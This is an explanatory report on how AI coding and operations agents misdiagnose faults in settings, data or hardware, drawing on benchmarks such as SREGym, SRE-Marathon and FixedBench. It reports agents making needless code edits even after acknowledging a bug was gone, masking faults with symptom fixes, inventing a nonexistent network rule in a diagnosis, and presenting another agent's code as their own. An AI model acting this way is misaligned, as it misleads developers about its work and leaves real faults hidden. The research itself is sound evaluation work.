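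Meiklejohn thinks perceived urgency makes agents drop their usual process. The agent agreed when he asked it, but that is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain itself will usually produce a plausible reason. A better test would give agents the same faults with and without the mention of a live show, but the log has no such comparison. The agents also helped write this log of their own mistakes. It doesn't count the tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its 31 incidents.

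The log's categories also don't record whether a fault lay in the code, a setting or the data. The closest is a label for unverified assumptions, with nine incidents. The log is good evidence that certain habits kept recurring in one project, and it gave Meiklejohn a reason to work on untested changes first. It can't show how often other people's agents have the same habits.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. In 11.56% of them, the agent had misread the codebase, the state of the system or some technical behaviour. Non-code faults can account for only part of that figure. It is also a share of complaints, so it leaves out mistaken edits that the developer did not notice.

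### Breaking changes in pull requests

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. Most research on these pull requests uses AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 agent pull requests, along with human ones for comparison.

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, used it to look for breaking changes, which are edits, such as renaming a function, that can stop other code from working with the edited part. They started with 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests from Python projects and kept the types of task most likely to affect a program's structure. Their tool compared the structure of each changed file before and after the edit. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the changes it flagged, and each agreed with about 94% or more.

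| Type of task | Agents: file changes with a potential break | Humans: file changes with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganizing code) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All of these | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better than humans on features and bug fixes, and worse on refactoring and chores. Ferdous and colleagues group performance work with features and fixes as work on which agents are more reliable, but the agents' rate on performance work was more than four times the humans'.

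These percentages are shares of file changes. Dividing the totals gives about 36 relevant file changes per human pull request and about five per agent pull request. Humans had the higher overall rate of potential breaks, and the gap would be even larger if counted per pull request. People may also have taken on bigger and riskier jobs, which this comparison can't rule out.

The bug-fix row is the most relevant here, and it is evidence against the idea that agents' fixes are generally reckless. But the tool would not have flagged the timeout edit from the web shop, because the function kept its name and parameters and only the meaning of a number changed. The tool does flag a renamed function even if nothing uses it, which is why Ferdous and colleagues call their results "potential" breaking changes.

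The high rate for chores may be a better clue, because routine upkeep often involves dependencies and build files. Agents doing this work probably run into more environment faults than agents adding features, but no one has checked whether those faults explain the breaks.

### Fixes that follow a merge

Another way to judge an edit is to see whether somebody has to repair it later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this for merged pull requests from popular open-source projects. For each one, they looked for a later fix, merged within 30 days, that changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one. In a sample that a person checked, 90% of the model's positive verdicts were correct.

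Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of human ones (95 of 4,063), a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

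When an agent's work needed a follow-up fix, the same agent opened it in 69.6% of cases and a human in 27.4%. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) similarly found that when agents link to earlier pull requests, they mostly do so to correct something. Leaving fixes to agents may save developers some typing, but an agent that misread the fault once could misread it again.

The method would miss many masked non-code faults. If a colleague fixed the problem by changing a setting outside the repository, no pull request would record it. Developers might also notice the eight-hour timeout only after the 30 days had ended. The true gap between agents and humans could be larger or smaller than 1.62, depending on how often humans also mask faults. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

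### Which costs researchers have measured

None of the available measurements isolates non-code faults. The figures below cover agents' work in general, or a single incident.

| Cost | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 16 hours on the sidebar; 24 hours to restore Grigorev's database | Reported in single cases |
| Review time | Company records from 22,000 developers | Measured, for AI use in general |
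| Later repairs | 1.62 times the human odds | Measured, for merged pull requests |
| Masked causes | The sidebar and the concert app | Reported in single cases |
| Breakage elsewhere | Potential breaking changes in Python projects | Measured from code structure, not from real failures |
| Weakened security checks | Simulated errors in Jha and colleagues' test | Measured in a test, with no documented real case |

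Most of the harm seems to be lost time. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 90.5% of the episodes wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. A language model rated severity, and it agreed with human experts on only 64% of a checked sample, so the exact share is doubtful. Only 9.33% of the episodes ended with a visible resolution, and in nine out of ten of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

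Nolan cites a July 2025 poll by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers and 17% of junior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved. It seems more likely that juniors notice fewer of the problems than that they produce better results with AI.

Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, compared each organization's period of lowest AI adoption with its period of highest adoption. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and time in review includes time spent waiting for a reviewer.

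Rejected work also takes up reviewers' time. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed. This isn't an error rate, because in research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists abandonment by reviewers, duplicates and failed builds or tests as the main reasons for rejection.

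A team can't easily tell in advance which pull requests will need the most attention. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict acceptance and review effort from what is visible when a pull request opens, such as its size and description. Their models predicted acceptance well but were much worse at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge, which probably depend on who is available and how the team works.

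*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend either to merge instantly or to fail repeatedly. A small edit that masks a bad setting and passes every test would probably fall in the first group, where reviewers spend the least time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review.

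The harm from masked causes is the hardest to measure, because a fix that successfully hides the real fault leads to no complaint or failed test. A researcher would have to work out what had been wrong behind each merged fix, using settings and data that the repository often doesn't contain. Pull-request records may also become scarcer. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes how the software company Zed has turned off pull requests for one of its tools, where developers now review changes inside their conversations with agents.

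Outages are easier to see, but people disagree about what caused them. Nolan reports that internal Amazon documents listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference later disappeared. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The company says its systems let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

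## Tests in which the fault lies in settings or the running system

Pull-request records rarely show what was wrong. Companies that run large online services often do find the cause of a serious outage, because their engineers write a postmortem, a report on the cause and how they restored service. Postmortems give a rough idea of how often the cause lies outside the code. To test whether agents can find such causes, researchers plant faults in a running system and let an agent look for them.

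### How often the code is to blame

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Satarin (2023) lists its results in slides on the paper. The examples in the table come from *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent test that uses the same seven categories.

| Root cause | Share of incidents | Example |
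|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | A new price check rejects valid prices below one dollar |
| Dependency failure | 16.4% | A service that other programs call becomes slow or unreachable |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | A machine runs out of processor time or network ports |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | A release names the wrong version of a program |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | An address points to a port where nothing is listening |
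| Database or network | 10.5% | A host name stops working |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% | The credentials for a shared cache stop working |

Code bugs were the largest group, but 73% of the incidents had some other cause. The study's figure for "non-code" causes is about 60% because it counts configuration bugs with code bugs.

In the model of rewards described earlier, this would put *p*, the chance that the code is at fault, at 0.27. For a coding agent's everyday work, *p* is probably much higher, because a developer who has just changed a function and sees its test fail has most likely broken the function. The incidents come from a single product, and the researchers left out about 35% of the candidate incidents because their postmortems were incomplete. Some of the dependency failures may also have been code bugs, in programs that another team maintained.

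Engineers ended only 7.9% of the incidents with a code fix. More often they rolled back a recent change (22.4%) or changed the infrastructure (21.1%). Rollbacks ended 47% of the incidents caused by configuration bugs, while correcting the setting ended 21%. (Microsoft's summary says that nearly 80% of the incidents caused by code or configuration bugs ended without a fix to either. Satarin applies that figure to all 152 incidents, which fits the published percentages better.)

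The 7.9% probably understates how often the code needed work. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026) points out that incident response and debugging have different goals. Responders want the service healthy as soon as possible, so they undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging, and they can repair the code afterwards.

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations. These are non-code faults, because the code is correct in a misconfiguration by the usual definition. *ConfTest* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites the study as finding that 27% of customer cases for one commercial storage system involved configuration errors, though the figure is also reported as 31%. Those customers were running a finished product, so a team still writing its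 program would probably see a smaller share.

Symptoms don't help much in telling configuration errors from bugs. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) notes that many configuration errors cause the same crashes, hangs and silent failures as bugs.

### Planting faults in a live system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do the work of site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. The benchmark sets up a small online service, such as a shop or a hotel-booking site, and then breaks something in it. The service runs on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts the programs that make up a service. The benchmark's 90 problems include wrong port numbers, missing environment variables, buggy code and simulated disk errors.

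Some older tests create only a symptom, for example by running a tool that keeps killing a program until somebody stops the tool. SREGym instead plants a defect for the agent to find and fix.

Half the runs also include noise, meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves, such as a program restarting or the network losing a few packets. The benchmark picks two disturbances at random every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes.

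The agent can read logs, performance measurements and traces, which record a request's path between programs. It can also run Kubernetes commands that change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then tries to fix the fault. A program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. A language model grades the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the right component. Its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 samples.

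Clark and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Stratus three times on each problem. Stratus is an agent built for this kind of work. Each cell in the table below gives the result without noise, then the result with noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful fix | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
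| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

The two coding agents diagnosed faults better than the specialist. Noise lowered diagnosis scores by about ten points for three of the four combinations, but it made almost no difference to Claude Code's fixes. Results for small groups of problems are less reliable. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code's combined score rose from 28.2% without noise to 48.7% with it, probably by chance.

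Comparing the columns shows how often an agent fixed a fault it had misdiagnosed. Without noise, Claude Code did this in about 15% of its runs, or roughly one in five of its successful fixes. Sometimes an agent applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and it happened to work. In other runs the agent saw that the failure was still there and reconsidered. These fixes were real, because the benchmark checks that the fault itself is gone. Clark and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, ITBench, can count masking as a success, since a script that just keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of 18 problems by clearing the alert and leaving the defect in place.

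One SREGym problem resembles the web shop's timeout. The benchmark sets a connection timeout of 50 milliseconds, allows 30 retries and sends heavy traffic. After a brief slowdown, every request times out, and the retries keep the service overloaded even after the slowdown ends. In problems of this type, agents usually found the bad application setting, which appears in the traces and in the deployed configuration, but almost always missed a separate CPU or memory limit that helped keep the service overloaded. Agents that can read live settings therefore seem able to recognize a bad one, at least when its effects are easy to see.

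### A wrong password that looked like a lack of memory

In another problem, the benchmark sets an invalid password on a running Valkey database. A program that depends on the database can no longer log in, so it crashes.

An agent investigating the crash finds that the program's container, the package it runs in, has a low memory limit. Kubernetes kills programs that exceed their limits, so memory is a reasonable first suspicion.

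The agent then finds better evidence. Before the program starts, a small check successfully opens a network connection to the database, but the program's own attempt to connect fails.

The start-up check tests only whether something responds at the database's address, without logging in. Its success means that the database was running and the program could reach it over the network. The failure came at a later step, when the program has to supply a password. A lack of memory doesn't readily explain why one connection worked and the other failed. Logging in by hand with the program's password, or swapping in a password known to work, would have shown whether the password was at fault.

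The agents often blamed memory anyway. In one run, the agent repeatedly named `requirepass`, the setting that controls the database password, as a possible cause but still settled on memory. Clark and colleagues don't say in how many runs this happened.

Raising the memory limit would leave the password wrong. It is also the remedy the agent chose in Böckeler's second Docker case.

### How an early diagnosis steers what follows

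Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested tended to treat the first plausible oddity as the cause of the failure. Once an agent had written down a cause, it read later evidence as support and stopped coming up with alternatives.

The agents ran an average of between 19 and 28 read-only commands before changing anything, but they often looked in the wrong place. In one problem, the fault was an environment variable missing from a shop's frontend. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at the frontend in any run. Stratus found a low memory limit elsewhere and raised it, while Claude Code concentrated on the system that collects traces.

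Another agent invented a cause. The real fault was a setting that made programs pause too often to clear unused memory, combined with a resource limit. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs and decided that the network was slow. It then reported a `netem` rule that added 150 milliseconds in each direction and proposed fixes for it, but no such rule existed. `netem` is mainly used to simulate bad networks, so the agent may have been guessing how a benchmark would create the delay.

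Writing a diagnosis down may matter so much because the model's input at each step includes its earlier text, so a guess it wrote ten steps ago is part of the evidence it works from. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it here. SREGym's format may add to the effect, since an agent has to submit a diagnosis before it starts on the fix. A coding agent in ordinary use can leave the question open for longer.

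Success rates were 25 to 46 percentage points lower when the first diagnosis was wrong. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that agents fixate on their first diagnosis, because faults that are hard to diagnose are probably also hard to fix. A better test would give some agents a wrong diagnosis at the start and others none, then compare how often each group found the real cause.

Agents can also recover from a wrong diagnosis. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 attempts at a fix after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one, and ran about four times as many read-only commands. With noise, the averages were almost the same (1.61 and 1.55), but the agent often ran out of time, so it may have had no chance to try again.

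The disk problem is the most relevant to source code. The benchmark makes a disk return occasional errors when programs read files, and databases on that machine crash with an "input/output error". Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried this problem three times without noise, and none of the nine runs identified a faulty disk. The benchmark's appendix lists several wrong explanations, including dropped connections, too much traffic and an application that failed to handle the error gracefully, but according to the main text, all the agents blamed the application's error handling.

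On either account, some agents blamed working software for a hardware fault. An agent with access to the source files might well have added error handling, which would mask a failing disk. But SREGym's tools change the running system, so the test can't show whether an agent would have done so.

### Noticing a set-up error and fixing it

*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) describes an older test that breaks the process into smaller steps. The researchers took set-up instructions from 323 software projects and planted errors in them, such as a Python version that the project doesn't support or two steps in the wrong order. The agent had to say what kinds of error it found, describe them, propose fixes and write a script that set up the project. It passed only if the environment was built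 and the test files ran correctly.

These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4. The column for kinds of error gives F1 scores, which fall when an agent misses planted errors or reports errors that aren't there.

| Agent | Kinds of error (F1) | Correct description | Correct fix proposed | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.8 | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| SWE-Agent | 58.2 | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
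| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run, built for set-up work | 60.6 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents can locate errors but struggle to turn what they learn into a working repair. In some runs, for example, the agent suggested the right command but then left it out of the script, or introduced a new fault.

But part of the drop in the last column comes from the scoring. The instructions contained an average of about 2.3 planted errors, and missing just one could fail the whole run. If OpenHands fixed each error independently 36.1% of the time, it would fix both errors in a set of instructions with two only about 13% of the time, which isn't far above its actual score of 10.6%. The agents may have been better at acting on a diagnosis than the last column suggests.

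The agents also reported many errors that nobody had planted. More than half of the error types reported by OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 were wrong. GPT-4.1 on its own caught 90.6% of the planted types, but two-thirds of its reports were false alarms. The task told agents to look for errors, which may explain some of the false alarms.

All the models in this test are now more than a year old, so current agents would probably score higher.

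### Which remedy agents choose

Agents clearly misdiagnose many faults that lie outside the code, but these tests can give little evidence of whether they then make needless edits to source code. In SREGym the agents mostly changed settings or restarted programs, and in the test by Kuang and colleagues they wrote a set-up script. A direct test would plant a bad setting, let the agent change either the settings or the source, and record which it changed. No such test appears to have been published.

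SRE-Marathon (Tian and colleagues, September 2026) comes close to this kind of test. Its tools let an agent change a setting, undo a release or restart a program, but also read the source, write a patch and deploy it. The benchmark draws on a catalogue of 700 faults, including 224 code bugs and 203 configuration bugs.

It sorts these faults by cause, regardless of the form the change took. A source patch whose only defect is a wrong setting therefore counts as a configuration fault. The right repair is to revert the source file, so a researcher who measured needless edits by counting all edits to source files would wrongly count that repair as needless.

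Code bugs and configuration bugs can still be hard to tell apart. A new length limit that is set too low counts as a code bug, but it counts as a configuration bug when a program looks for a setting under a new name and the deployment still supplies the old one. The web shop would have this second fault if a developer renamed `TIMEOUT` to `TIMEOUT_MS` and forgot to update one of the deploys, and changing either the code or the deploy would fix it. Borderline cases aren't especially rare. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) summarizes a study by Liu and colleagues in which 7% of the incidents caused by software bugs came from mistakes in constants, including configuration written directly into the code.

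The agents faced a heavy load because each run planted about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. Most faults lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the agent had just under two minutes at a time to respond. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they expired.

| Method | Overall score out of 100, with Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules | 41.3 | 31.3 |
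| Claude Code | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Codex | 8.1 | 20.4 |

A script that used no language model scored 33.5. These results are weak evidence of how Claude Code and Codex perform in normal use, because Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models for both and switched off their shells. Load probably also affected the results a good deal. In shorter runs with only five faults, a simpler agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full runs, although other conditions also differed.

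When the agents did act, they usually found the right service but applied a remedy that didn't work. In one run, a release named the wrong version of a program and needed to be rolled back. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes, which had no effect, and then a change to the deployment file, which the benchmark's safety rules rejected. None of these attempts edited the program's source. It rolled the release back two minutes before the fault expired, too late for the repair to count.

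By contrast, another agent, ORBIT, running with GPT-5.6 Luna, passed repairs to a helper for fixing source code, but the helper never submitted a patch. Two examples are far too few to show a preference either way.

Tian and colleagues publish no results by type of fault or by remedy, and their repair score treats a rollback and a corrected patch alike. But the benchmark records every tool call, and the cause of every planted fault is known, so a researcher with the recordings could count how often an agent proposed a source patch for a configuration fault. The count from the existing runs would be small, since the simpler agent made only 46 changes in its three full runs. Runs with fewer faults and more time for each would give the agents more chances to choose a remedy.

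## Tests in which the correct patch is empty

Researchers have counted needless edits to source code in a simpler test than one with a planted fault. They give the agent a false bug report when neither the code nor anything else is faulty, so any change it makes to the code is needless.

### How FixedBench works

FixedBench, the benchmark behind the action bias finding, consists of 200 tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues picked at random from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers commit the maintainers' fix before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent can run the project's tests straight away, and the fix is the latest commit in the project's history.

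The agent passes if it does not change the executable code. It may add tests, update the documentation or write a comment that the bug is gone. A filter removes such changes from the patch, and the run fails if anything remains.

The filter works partly by file name and drops any file without a code extension such as `.py` or `.c`, so an agent that changed only a YAML settings file would probably be scored as having changed nothing. This hardly matters when the bug is already fixed, but it would be a problem for anyone reusing the benchmark for non-code faults.

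The rule is strict in other ways. An agent would fail for fixing a real bug it noticed nearby, or for making a harmless tidy-up. The score also doesn't show whether an edit broke anything.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models, each in its usual harness: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. They also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness. The 35 to 65% range given earlier for needless edits comes from runs in which the agents received only the bug report.

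The paper gives exact rates for only some of these combinations. A blog post on Codex CLI, *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026), lists the rest, with correct abstention at 68.0% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 50.3% for Qwen3.5-122B and 36.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 68.0% figure can't be quite right, because the paper puts every model at 67% or below. If it is roughly right, the harness changed the rate by about ten percentage points, since GPT-5.3 Codex abstained in only 57.6% of cases in Sorcar.

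### Four ways of putting the request

The main experiment varied the instructions. Each version contains the full bug report, and the differences between them are small.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6: left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Please edit the codebase to address this | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
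| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or, if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of four to seven points. The last version, which the paper calls "Abstain or Fix", improved both models by more than chance would explain. It also raised GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar from 57.6% to 83.5%.

The instruction in the third row, to reproduce the issue before fixing it, made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse by 13 points. This is surprising because reproducing a bug first is standard advice, and an agent that tries to reproduce an absent bug should find out that it is absent. One possible explanation for the result is that the instruction goes directly from reproducing the issue to fixing it, so an agent that finds nothing to reproduce is still told to fix something. The fourth version mainly adds one sentence: "If the issue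 is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes."

The researchers also tried the four versions on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, where the bug is real. Sonnet 4.6 resolved between 70.0% and 72.5% of them with every version. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 60.8% with the bug report alone, 65.5% with Abstain or Fix and 69.0% when told to edit the codebase. Those differences are within the margin of error. Still, a developer who tuned GPT-5.4 mini's instructions on ordinary SWE-bench tasks might well choose the instruction to edit the codebase, which did worst on code that was already fixed.

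### More evidence and more thinking

Agents might make some of the needless edits because they lack evidence. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues made the evidence easier to find in one variant and harder in another. In the easier variant, the repository already contained a test for the reported bug, which the agent could run and see pass. In the harder one, they deleted the project's history and left the agent to install the packages it needed.

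| Conditions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Report only, with a ready-made test for the bug | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Report only, standard conditions | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Report only, no history or working environment | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Told to edit, no history or working environment | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Abstain or Fix, no history or working environment | 72.9% | 85.0% |

Better evidence helped, but both agents still made edits in more than a quarter of cases even when they had a passing test for the exact bug. GPT-5.4 mini did better with the right instructions and hardly any evidence (85.0%) than with good evidence and no instructions (70.0%). Sonnet 4.6 did almost equally well under both conditions.

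The harder variant removed both the history and the environment, so it can't show which mattered more. Knowing this would be useful because a developer can easily give an agent the project's history but may find it harder to give it an accurate copy of production.

Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The rate rose at every step, but with only four levels even that gives a *p*-value of 0.083, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini at extra-high effort left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. The two results for what seems to be the same setting differ by 5.3 percentage points, more than the 4.3 points between low and extra high.

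Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents misunderstand the task, and that reasoning longer about the wrong task doesn't help. The small effect of raising reasoning effort fits that conclusion, though it was tested on only one small model.

### What agents did before they edited

To see how the needless edits came about, the researchers read 50 of Sonnet 4.6's runs, defined ten kinds of behaviour, such as looking at the project's history or adding a test, and had GPT-5.4 label the remaining runs. About 80% of the labels GPT-5.4 applied matched a human's, and it applied 75% of the labels the human had. The researchers gave it the commands and their output but not Sonnet's reasoning.

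With the bug report alone, the runs that left the code alone looked different from the others:

| Behaviour | Runs that left the code alone | Runs with needless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the project's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In 87.1% of the runs with needless edits, the agent fixed a similar problem to the one in the report. In 47.1% it made a change that had no effect on what the program did, though GPT-5.4 applied that label more often than the human did. (A run can have several labels.)

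ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, where part of the team works, describes individual runs in a blog post on an earlier version of the study. In one, GPT-5.4 mini received a report about the part of the web framework Django that opens a PostgreSQL database. It edited that code before running a test or looking at the history, then ran the relevant test and submitted the edit anyway. In another, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the reported bug. It then imagined a bug in unrelated code and committed a change to that code without checking whether the change did anything.

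GLM-5's mistake is the more worrying of the two, because giving the agent more evidence would not have prevented it. With the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 70 of its 200 runs. In 25.7% of those 70 runs, or about 18, it had acknowledged that the bug was gone. In the other 52 or so, it showed no sign of having noticed. GPT-5.4 couldn't see the model's reasoning, so it probably missed some runs in which Sonnet 4.6 noticed but didn't say so. Still, on these figures, failing to notice was the more common problem.

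The instruction to reproduce the bug changed that balance. The table gives Sonnet 4.6's behaviour under three of the four versions.

| Instructions | Reproduced before editing | Acknowledged that the bug was gone | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Abstain or Fix | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug made it much more likely to do so and somewhat more likely to notice that the bug was gone, but hardly more likely to leave the code alone. In 159 runs with this instruction, the agent acknowledged that there was no bug, but it left the code alone in only 131. It therefore edited the code in at least 28 runs despite acknowledging that there was no bug, and these runs account for at least 41% of its needless edits under this instruction.

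In the earlier comparison, agents that reproduced the bug first were more likely to abstain, but when the researchers raised the rate of reproduction directly, abstention didn't rise with it. Perhaps the runs with early reproduction were simply more careful. Permission to stop seems to have made the difference, since Abstain or Fix led to about as many realizations as the reproduction instruction and far fewer edits.

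### When the earlier fix was wrong

An agent that always submitted an empty patch would get a perfect score on FixedBench. To find out whether agents abstain for the right reason, Gloaguen and colleagues built a second set of 150 tasks in which the correct response is to edit the code. They had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt each bug, and kept the attempts that failed the project's tests. The agent under test then received the bug report and the code with the failed fix already in it.

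The agents mostly left the broken code alone. The table sets these results beside those for correctly fixed code.

| Model and instructions | Left alone when the fix was correct (right) | Left alone when the fix was wrong (mistaken) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Abstain or Fix | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Abstain or Fix | 88.5% | 93.6% |

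An agent that could tell good code from bad would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. In every row, the second figure is higher. The second set of tasks contains harder bugs, because a weak model had failed on all of them. That could explain why agents that tried to repair the code seldom succeeded, but it less easily explains the cases in which agents didn't try.

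An action bias does not easily explain this result, because agents that simply preferred to act would have edited the broken code at least as often as the sound code. Agents may instead be poor at judging whether a fix works, while the instructions determine how often they edit, whether or not the code is broken. If so, Abstain or Fix made agents more reluctant to edit in general but no better at choosing when to do so.

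In a related test, *SWE-Residual* (2026) measures how well agents continue another agent's failed work. When starting from scratch, the agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the earlier work had failed, but when starting from that work, they passed 14.4% to 47.7% of them. *SWE-Residual* calls this "acceptance bias", because the agents used the existing work to define what remained to be done.

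In one case, another agent's earlier work failed 11 tests, and the agent passed all 11 when it started afresh. When it inherited the work, it failed to edit a file that needed changes and described the other agent's code as its own. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other recent models, runs that kept more of the earlier work than the model's median succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often.

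The same agent could show both acceptance bias and action bias, although they sound like opposites. It might trust an earlier commit's description of what it fixed, and still tend to submit a patch whether or not one is needed.

### When the careful instruction pays

Abstain or Fix prevents needless edits to code that is already fixed, but it also leads to missed repairs in code that is only partly fixed. Whether a team benefits depends on how much of each kind of code it has.

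Let *q* be the share of already-fixed reports among these two kinds. For Sonnet 4.6, the instruction raises correct abstention by 15.5 points and mistaken abstention by 10.6 points. If both errors are equally bad, the instruction helps overall when 15.5*q* > 10.6(1 − *q*), which is when *q* is above 10.6/26.1, or about 41%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increases are 28.0 and 16.3 points, so the threshold is 16.3/44.3, or about 37%. The calculation leaves out reports of new bugs because the instruction made no clear difference there.

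If a team's queue held ten reports of fixed bugs and five of partly fixed bugs, *q* would be 67% and the team would have a net gain with either model.

Wrongly reporting that a bug is gone may be worse than making a needless edit, because somebody may close the report and leave users with the bug, while a needless edit may do no harm. But most of the edits that the agents made to partly fixed code didn't repair it. Sonnet 4.6 resolved only 8.7% of those tasks with the bug report alone and 6.0% with Abstain or Fix, so the instruction lowered the repair rate by 2.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 5.3% and 2.9%.

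| How to count a mistaken abstention | Break-even *q*, Sonnet 4.6 | Break-even *q*, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a needless edit | 41% | 37% |
| Three times as bad | 67% | 64% |
| Only if the agent would otherwise have repaired the bug | 15% | 8% |

The last row is the least certain because it is based on very few successful repairs. It suits teams where a person reads the agent's report before closing anything, while the second row is more relevant to teams that close reports automatically.

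Nobody seems to have measured *q* for a working team. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates, but a duplicate can also describe a bug that is still open.

### Training or instructions?

People disagree about why agents make these edits, though few dispute that they do. Gloaguen and colleagues blame training on tasks that nearly always require a change, which is the scoring theory described earlier.

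Doug Seven, who builds AI coding tools, argues in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (March 2026) that the researchers "have the causality backwards". He compares the agent to a junior engineer who is told to fix a bug and will change something, because coming back with nothing feels like failing. The same engineer may report that the code looks fine if asked to review it and decide whether it needs changes. Seven's main evidence is that GPT-5.4 mini went from 24% to 77% when the instructions allowed it to abstain, which he takes as a sign that "the capability was there".

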